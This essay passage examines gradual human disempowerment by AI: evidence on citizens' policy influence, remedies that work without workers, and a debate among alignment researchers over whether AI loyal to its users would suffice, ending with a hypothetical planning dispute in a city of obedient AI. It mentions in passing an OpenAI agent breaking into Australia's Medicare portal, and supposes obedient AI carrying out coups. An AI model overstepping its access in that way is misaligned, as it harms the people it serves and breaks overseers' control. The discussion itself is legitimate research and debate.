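Some leaders already want to rely less on officials. Farrell and Shalizi argue that speculation about human-level AI helped inspire the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal administration. DOGE used language models for many tasks, often with very bad results. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell distinguishes the project from other plans to make government more responsive by asking whom the government should respond to. If an official's only duty is to carry out the leader's programme,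 obedient AI looks like an ideal civil servant. DOGE's poor results support Farrell's expectation that replacing officials will be messy. They also suggest that a government may weaken its civil service before it has AI that can do the work.

### What majorities can already not do

David Manheim, who researches large-scale risks, raised the doubt about existing influence in a comment on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), a LessWrong forum post. He wrote that losing control implies having it, yet writers on disempowerment rarely define the control people have now. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a company to turn off a data centre and stop running a particular AI model, they couldn't reliably make this happen, because the law protects the company and procedures take time. Manheim thinks even a supermajority probably couldn't do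 it reliably, and certainly not quickly.

He concluded that critics could reasonably call the problem an old one, since companies already ignore laws and power is already concentrated. He thought AI had played little part in this so far and wasn't obviously making it worse, except by concentrating wealth and power.

David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that AI had contributed over the last couple of years, and for longer if one counts other technologies that process information and model people to turn money into influence. He later suggested algorithmic trading and marketing as examples. Manheim answered that this had been a trend for a couple of decades at most, and Krueger roughly agreed. Krueger said he was closer to those who see gradual disempowerment as a continuing trend, whereas his co-author David Duvenaud would stress that things change once people become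 redundant.

These two views imply different warning signs. If the loss is a continuing trend, people's influence should already be shrinking measurably. If people lose influence when they become redundant, it may hold up until late. A railway that automates everything except driving still has to bargain with its drivers, who may even win higher pay because only they can stop the trains. They lose that leverage when the trains drive themselves, but wage and strike figures could look healthy until then and so give little warning.

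Manheim's example shows that majorities have less control than people often assume, but not that they have none. Rules that stop a majority from closing a business overnight also protect unpopular people, so they are not simply a failure of control. A large majority that includes enough legislators can change the law, given time. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 show that majorities sometimes succeed even without legislators. But in his interview with Sahay, Farrell describes public anger over data centres and a sense of powerlessness, with no institutions to act on them.

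### How often Americans get the policies they want

The best-known attempt to measure ordinary people's influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a proposed change in national policy. For each proposal, they estimated support at the middle of the income scale and among affluent people, those with higher incomes than 90 per cent of the population. They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed the proposal, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

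Because rich and middle-income people often want the same things, policy that follows one group will appear to follow the other too. Gilens and Page therefore used regression, which estimates the effect of each group's views while holding the others constant. Middle-income support then made almost no difference, as a proposal had about a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether few or nearly all middle-income people favoured it. The chance rose from 18 per cent when one in five affluent people favoured a change to 45 per cent when four in five did. Organised interest groups, especially those representing business, also had substantial influence.

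Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, had already concluded that under most circumstances the preferences of most Americans have essentially no impact on policy. But he also found that governments took more notice of the wider public when an election was near or when the parties were evenly matched in Congress. This suggests that votes have some influence of their own, although it can't show whether they would keep it if governments no longer needed people's work.

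Critics have concentrated on how rarely the two income groups disagree. Winship's *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes* notes that the correlation between their views is 0.78, where 1 would mean identical preferences. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same data in *When do the rich win* and found that the rich and the middle class agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. By their count, reported in Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on only 185 proposals. The rich got their way on 98 of these, or 53 per cent, and the middle class on 87, a gap so small that it could easily be due to chance.

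The true difference could also be larger. With only 185 cases, the result is consistent with the rich winning anywhere from about 46 to 60 per cent of disagreements. Counting wins raises a further difficulty, because American politics favours leaving policy as it is. Even when four in five Americans wanted a change, they got it only about 43 per cent of the time. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) cites Gilens on this bias when assessing the critics' method.

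Suppose the rich want 100 changes that the middle class opposes, and the middle class wants 100 others that the rich oppose. The government adopts 40 of the first set and 30 of the second. The rich have won 110 of the 200 disputes, or 55 per cent, counting the 40 changes they got and the 70 they prevented. They got a third more of the changes they wanted than the middle class did, even though the two groups won nearly equal shares of the disputes.

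Newer research from other countries also finds an advantage for the better off, though its size varies. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer report in *Not just money* (2021) that German policy between 1980 and 2013 followed the opinions of better-off citizens far more closely than those of the poor. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compare many countries in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024) and find a slight advantage for the rich. The evidence therefore supports the claim that ordinary people have less influence than democratic theory implies, but not that they have none.

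### Losing agreement as well as influence

Even if Gilens and Page are right, most people often get what they want, because the people with influence want it too. Gilens calls this "democracy by coincidence". It closely resembles implicit alignment, in which institutions serve people without anyone steering them, and it could weaken in the same way.

The affluent group in these data had incomes starting at about 146,000 dollars a year in 2012, and many of its members were managers, doctors or lawyers who lived mainly on their salaries. They had reasons to share the middle class's interest in jobs and good schools. People who lived on income from AI would have fewer reasons to share it.

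Suppose, for simplicity, that the government always does what one group or the other wants. If the groups agree on 90 proposals out of 100 and the middle class wins half the disputes, it loses on five proposals. Suppose influence then passes to owners of AI who agree with the middle class on only 60 proposals. The middle class now loses on 20 if it still wins half the disputes, and on 40 if it never wins. So people could lose a lot even if they already had no influence, because the interests of the powerful had moved away from theirs. AI owners would still need clean air and public order, so some agreement would remain, but it could fall sharply on taxes, wages and education.

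The surveys also asked about proposed changes, so they provide little evidence about the schools, courts and pensions that governments keep running and nobody seriously proposes to abolish. Citizens may depend heavily on existing laws even if they never influence a new one.

The critics are nevertheless right that if people's leverage was already small, AI has less of it to remove, which weakens the argument's opening premises. A farm worker in a dictatorship funded by oil, for example, has little influence to lose. The case for urgency is strongest for people whom institutions now serve fairly well, such as workers with scarce skills in democracies.

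People with little leverage may still lose the chance to gain some. British working men had little influence in 1800 and won the vote decades later, when employers needed them. AI could close the same route, through factory and office work, to people in poor countries who hope to follow it. This is also a reason for urgency, but a more speculative one, because nobody knows how many of those countries would have succeeded.

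### Whether talk of future AI is a distraction

In 2017, Chiang was less worried about superintelligence than about Google, Facebook and Amazon. He pointed out that it was almost impossible to run a business online without Google's services. He considered whether technology companies were using frightening stories about AI to divert attention from themselves, but rejected the idea, partly because Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. He complained that people find it more fun to think about building friendly AI than about regulating an industry. Years later, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

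Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such distraction happens in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with about 10,800 people, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. These readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about readers' worries, but it doesn't settle what happens to legislators' time or research budgets, which, unlike worry, are limited.

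Farrell's version of the complaint is about those limited resources. In *How should social science think about AI?* (2026), he writes that the Trump administration is cutting public money for political science, economics and sociology while OpenAI and Anthropic promise enormous sums for research on the move to an AI economy. He and his co-authors say the companies would rather smooth that transition than question it. Farrell also thinks AI companies' researchers are so preoccupied with aligning new intelligent beings that they neglect ordinary matters such as cybersecurity. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal suggests this neglect can be harmful, although preventing such break-ins is also a matter of alignment.

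The complaint applies well to someone who worries only about a rebellious superintelligence, but less well to the argument that power structures need aligning, because that argument is largely about existing companies and governments. A campaigner who accepts that argument has more reason to care about Google's dominance.

Policies motivated by concern about the future can still worsen present concentrations of power. A government that feared dangerous AI might introduce strict licensing. It might also let the leading companies cooperate closely on safety, which competition authorities would have good reason to oppose.

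### Which familiar remedies still work without workers

Many of the remedies are older than AI. Competition law, limits on money in politics and labour rights would all do some good even if AI turned out to be less capable than expected, so a legislature can adopt them without first settling the dispute about AI's future. But some would work better than others in an economy that needed little human labour.

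Competition law gives customers alternatives whether or not they have jobs. But customers still need money, so in an economy without wages it would work only alongside some form of redistribution. Competition law is also slow. The US government sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that the company had broken the law, and in September 2025 refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI products had by then begun to compete with search.

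More competition would also ease only one of the two fears behind the argument. It would make it harder for a few owners to dominate everyone else, but it would add to the pressure on companies to replace people with AI. Competition law may even prevent companies from agreeing to slow down.

Farrell tells Sahay that the industry may come to resemble a utility controlled by a few leading companies. Governments have long regulated such businesses by limiting their prices and obliging them to serve everyone. Such regulation needs only a regulator that the companies can't ignore, so it doesn't depend on workers either. Farrell also considers a chaotic market full of freely available models. Competition would then be plentiful, and regulators would struggle to control anyone.

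Limits on money in politics would matter more if AI made its owners much richer. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light regulation of AI, with more than 100 million dollars in initial commitments. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the government may not cap independent political spending of this kind, so a limit would require a constitutional amendment or for the court to reverse itself. Such limits could work even if the economy no longer needed human labour, as long as elections still decided who governed.

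Spending limits might not achieve as much as their supporters hope. German parties depend far less on private donations than American politicians do, yet Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer found that German policy also favoured the better off. Part of the explanation may be that few members of parliament have ever done working-class jobs, which spending limits would not change.

Labour rights depend most on employers needing people. A strike puts pressure on an employer only to the extent that the employer needs the strikers' work, and a minimum wage helps only those who have jobs. Seats on company boards look more durable, because the law can guarantee them without a strike. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give workers' representatives half the seats on the supervisory board, which oversees management. But a company that ran on AI and employed 200 people would fall below the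 threshold. Parliament could base the rule on revenue instead, but it would then have to decide whether the seats should go to customers, local residents or the public at large. Unions would have the most say in that decision while their members could still shut the company down by striking.

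## The objection that AI systems loyal to their users would be enough

Competition law, spending limits and seats on company boards all give outsiders some control over an institution. Another group of critics thinks people will need less of this control if AI reliably does what its users ask. These critics worry mainly about AI that acts against its developer's or user's wishes, as when an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. If developers could prevent that, everyone might have a loyal adviser that could read every contract, budget and draft law affecting them. People would then notice threats to their interests while they still had the votes and money to stop them.

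### One user or all of society

An early version of this dispute took place in the comments on AI researcher Andrew Critch's survey *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), which scored ten fields by how much they help prevent AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction. Teaching AI systems their users' preferences and making the systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions each scored 1 out of 10, while research on holding people and institutions accountable for what AI does scored 8. Critch expected companies to work on reliability anyway, because they can't sell unreliable products, and thought extra research would mostly lead to earlier releases.

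Critch's main worry was that alignment research usually studies one person and one AI system, while the world will contain many of both. Suppose people carry out some operation with AI a million times, with a small chance of disaster each time. Critch calculates that each operation must be 99.99994 per cent safe on average to give even a 55 per cent chance that no disaster happens. Tests with a single user would almost certainly miss a danger that rare.

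Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment, restated his point as a distinction. Atomic alignment means getting one AI system to serve one user. Social alignment means getting all AI systems together to serve society. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, draw a similar line between direct and social alignment. Kosoy described three possible outcomes:

- Atomic alignment falls behind AI's growing abilities. AI serves nobody, and the future contains almost nothing that people value.
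- Atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment does not. AI serves a small minority, who gain absolute power and abuse it, or rival factions go to war.
- Both keep up, and AI serves everyone.

Loyal AI rules out the first outcome, but not the second. Even so, Kosoy was not convinced that researchers should focus on social alignment. If AI that obeys its user is hard to build but would make the social problem easy to solve, researchers should work on obedience first.

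### The question about mechanism

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, doubted that the second outcome would follow. A company or government can use the same alignment techniques as an individual. If it represented its shareholders or citizens before, he saw no reason why it would stop once it had AI that does what it wants. People's own AI systems could also deal with one another through existing markets and democracies. Christiano asked Kosoy to name any mechanism by which AI would stop an organisation from representing its members.

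Kosoy's answer depended on how much extra spending improves an AI system. If heavy investment brings ever larger gains in ability, one system may outclass all others, and whoever controls it would control everything. If the gains from extra spending are small, people's own systems may together match those of companies and governments, and loyal AI would be close to enough if those systems could cooperate. Between these extremes, there would be many powerful systems but far fewer than people. Companies and governments would use their wealth to get them, and everyone else would gradually cease to matter unless the law forced wider access.

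This explains how poorer people could fall behind companies, but not why an elected government would stop serving its voters, so it only partly answers Christiano. Kosoy's preferred solution was an AI system designed to collect everyone's wishes and combine them fairly. Christiano thought this unlikely, and probably undesirable if it meant replacing the state with a calculation.

Critch replied to Christiano that "turning up the volume" on what each person can do doesn't make a society healthier and might speed up its destruction. He wanted developers to build AI that fits into society, so that outsiders can see what it does and whether it is fair. Without that, he expected people to fight over what other people's systems were doing.

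Christiano didn't think computer scientists were the best people to improve institutions ahead of advanced AI, but he agreed that improving them was one of the most important things anyone could do. His question is therefore weaker support for the view that obedient AI is enough than it first appears.

### Davidson's case that people would keep control

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, gives the fullest version of the objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his 2025 response to Kulveit and colleagues. He doubts that everyone, including the powerful, could lose power to aligned AI.

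On the economy, Davidson questions whether AI systems would own much. An owner under pressure from competitors can let an AI system run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could add more of them so quickly that their pay would fall to the cost of running them, leaving them little to save. Governments could tax whatever was left. He also suggests that a state could use taxes on AI to give everyone money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. People would then have an income that didn't depend on the government redistributing money every year.

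Davidson accepts one of the paper's main points about culture, which is that societies whose beliefs made their people unproductive used to lose out to others, and that AI could remove this check. But he argues that people would still have the money, so they would decide which books, films and AI companions were worth making. He expects those who let AI products exploit them to do visibly badly, and others to copy the people who are flourishing.

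He thinks many problems of overseeing the state would disappear if everyone had an AI system that represented their political interests. He also expects that the heads of leading states and AI companies would cooperate to keep their power if they had truthful advice. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish anyone who broke an agreement, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

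Davidson goes further and argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, because people are often selfish and incompetent. He compares human decision-making in a world with such AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The comparison assumes that the AI acts in the interests of everyone affected. A well-meaning parent may decide better than a child, but an AI system that perfectly obeys a landlord does not protect the tenant's interests any better.

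### Who the AI obeys

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, then aligned AI solves the problem by definition. But if it means doing what the developer wants and resolving conflicts among those wants reasonably well, he thinks people could still lose their influence.

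An AI system's principal is the person or body whose wishes it is meant to carry out. Kulveit sees two possible principals for a government's AI. One is the government as an institution, with its laws and procedures. Presidents and ministers would then mostly approve what the system proposed, much as the British government acts in the name of a king who decides very little. The other is a particular person, such as the president. Choosing that person would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects officials and citizens to fight it. Engineers can make a system obey either principal, but they can't settle which one it should obey.

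A government's actions now result from bargaining among thousands of politicians, judges and officials, many of whom can delay decisions or refuse to carry them out, so there is no single will for an AI system to obey. When AI replaces these people, somebody has to decide whose instructions it follows, and those who decide may not represent the public. This argument supplies much of the mechanism Christiano asked for.

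Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't notice that they were losing control and change the system's goals. He also asked why an AI system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people. The second question suggests a better arrangement than either of Kulveit's two. The law would require government AI to serve citizens, and independent courts would interpret that duty. But this would protect citizens only if leaders couldn't rewrite the law or ignore the courts.

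Another commenter objected to the comparison with kings, pointing out that Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed and that James II lost his throne after defying Parliament. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to others. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses kings to show that power slips away unnoticed, but it doesn't affect Kulveit's narrower point that a person can keep a title long after losing the power that came with it.

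### Competition, culture and property

One of Kulveit's co-authors argued that leaders might see the danger and accept it. A leader could agree to let AI systems take over in a hundred years in exchange for staying rich and powerful until then. Anyone who refused would fall behind, so even far-sighted leaders would feel pressure to accept. Leaders might also fail to agree on restraint because there is no obviously right way to divide the gains from cooperating.

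Davidson replied that this still requires misaligned AI, since a leader could hand over to a system that represents the leader's interests. The co-author disagreed, but also expected safer systems to perform so much worse that competition would discourage people from using them. With that second argument the co-author partly conceded Davidson's point, because the AI in use would then be misaligned. The argument also shows that inventing loyal AI isn't enough if companies lose money by using it.

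Kulveit answers that people's preferences come largely from the culture around them, so buyers control culture less firmly than Davidson suggests. His example is anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that he says influence right-wing debate in America and even what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson points out that people would own the AI systems that produced culture. But as another reply notes, people already publish clickbait for money, and companies competing for attention would direct their AI to do the same.

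A more hopeful comment suggested that extra spending on content may soon stop making it more engaging. If so, groups that defend human interests could hold people's attention with 1 per cent of the total budget, and people would choose what they found more appealing. But if each extra dollar keeps buying more attention, the richest producers will have much more influence over what people come to want.

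In the dispute about the economy, Kulveit argued that people who live on investments depend more heavily on the state, which enforces their ownership. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. That is true, but losing property would do more harm to people who live on it. A worker who loses all their savings can still earn, while a pensioner who loses their pension may have nothing to live on.

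People also need to be legally allowed to invest. A reply on Kulveit's behalf observed that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Even a loyal adviser could not have bought the shares for an ordinary client.

### An AI representative for everyone

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, accepts that personal AI representatives would help, but asks what happens when companies and states have them too. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. A cheap AI model would probably lose to a much stronger one. A company can also design its systems to share information and follow one plan, while citizens' systems serve people with different wishes. Kulveit concludes that people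 would still need a state committed to preserving their power.

He presents this as a bet. His research group tried to study how AI systems of unequal strength bargain with one another, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding.

Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, is more optimistic. In his view, aligned AI representatives that helped people use the power they have now would mostly solve the problem. He proposes requiring AI companies to let outside firms adapt and align their models for different users, so that people would not have to rely on the company that built a model to make it loyal to them. These firms would get deep access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, without the company having to publish them. Greenblatt also wants companies to release models more often,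 which would narrow the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI companies use internally.

Timing matters because AI representatives would help people use "the power they have now." *Alignment is not all you need* points out that AI may become good enough to solve these problems only when it is also good enough to cause them. Someone who gets an AI adviser after losing their job and the chance to strike has less power left to use, however good the advice. Representatives would therefore do the most good if they arrived before people lost that power.

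### A planning dispute in a city of obedient AI

In a hypothetical city, every resident, company and public agency has an AI system that does exactly what its user asks. A company wants to build a data centre next to 1,000 homes. It would gain 2 million dollars, but the noise would cost each household 3,000 dollars, or 3 million in total. A planning inspector will decide after reading evidence that the AI systems prepare. A resident can afford 20 dollars' worth of computing, and the company will spend 20,000.

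Suppose that equal budgets would give each side an even chance. The result then depends on how much extra computing helps:

| Effect of each tenfold increase in computing | Company's odds against one resident | Resident's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Multiplies the odds by 1.25 | About 2 to 1 | 34% |
| Doubles the odds | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| Multiplies the odds by 10 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |

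The top row applies to simple disputes, where any competent AI system would find the decisive fact, such as a noise limit that the plans clearly exceed. In these disputes, having a loyal AI system is much better than having no lawyer. The lower rows apply to complicated disputes, where the company's system can run thousands of noise forecasts and submit the most favourable one. Nobody yet knows which row best describes most disputes, so Kulveit's unfunded experiments would be useful.

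In the third row, the resident has an 11 per cent chance. If all 1,000 households pool their money, they match the company's budget and raise their chance to 50 per cent. AI would make pooling much easier than it is today, because the residents' systems could find everyone affected and agree within minutes that each household will pay if enough others do. This is a strong point in favour of personal representatives, though pooling works less well if some households want the data centre.

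The company can respond by spending 200,000 dollars, which brings its odds back to 2 to 1. Each household would then have to pay 200 dollars to restore an even chance. Both sides would have turned up the volume, in Critch's phrase, spending 400,000 dollars in total, and a project that does more harm than good would still have a 50 per cent chance of approval.

The city could require the company to spend as much on the residents' computing as on its own, so that the residents had an even chance without raising any money. But the company could do much of its research before applying, when its spending would not be counted.

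A duty to compensate the neighbours would work better. If the company had to pay every household 3,000 dollars, for a total of 3 million, it would drop a project worth 2 million whatever its computing budget. A project worth 4 million could go ahead without leaving the neighbours worse off. The city could set the payments in advance, based on noise measurements by an independent body, to keep the contest from shifting to the size of the payments. A vote among the neighbours would also reduce the company's advantage, but it would let them block a hospital that the rest of the city needed.

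The council has to adopt such a rule first, and the company can spend a thousand times as much as any resident on lobbying against it. The inspector's AI also takes instructions from someone. If the mayor wants the data centre's taxes and can tell the system what to recommend, the residents' evidence won't matter. A human inspector might refuse or talk to a journalist, but an obedient system would write the report, just as obedient military AI would carry out a coup.

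The city needs AI systems that obey their orders. A compensation law would achieve little if the company's AI falsified noise readings against its owner's instructions. But even though every system in this city is obedient, the residents' chances still depend on who can give the inspector's AI orders and how much computing each side can buy. Loyal AI would be enough if extra computing made little difference and the residents could hold the mayor to account.
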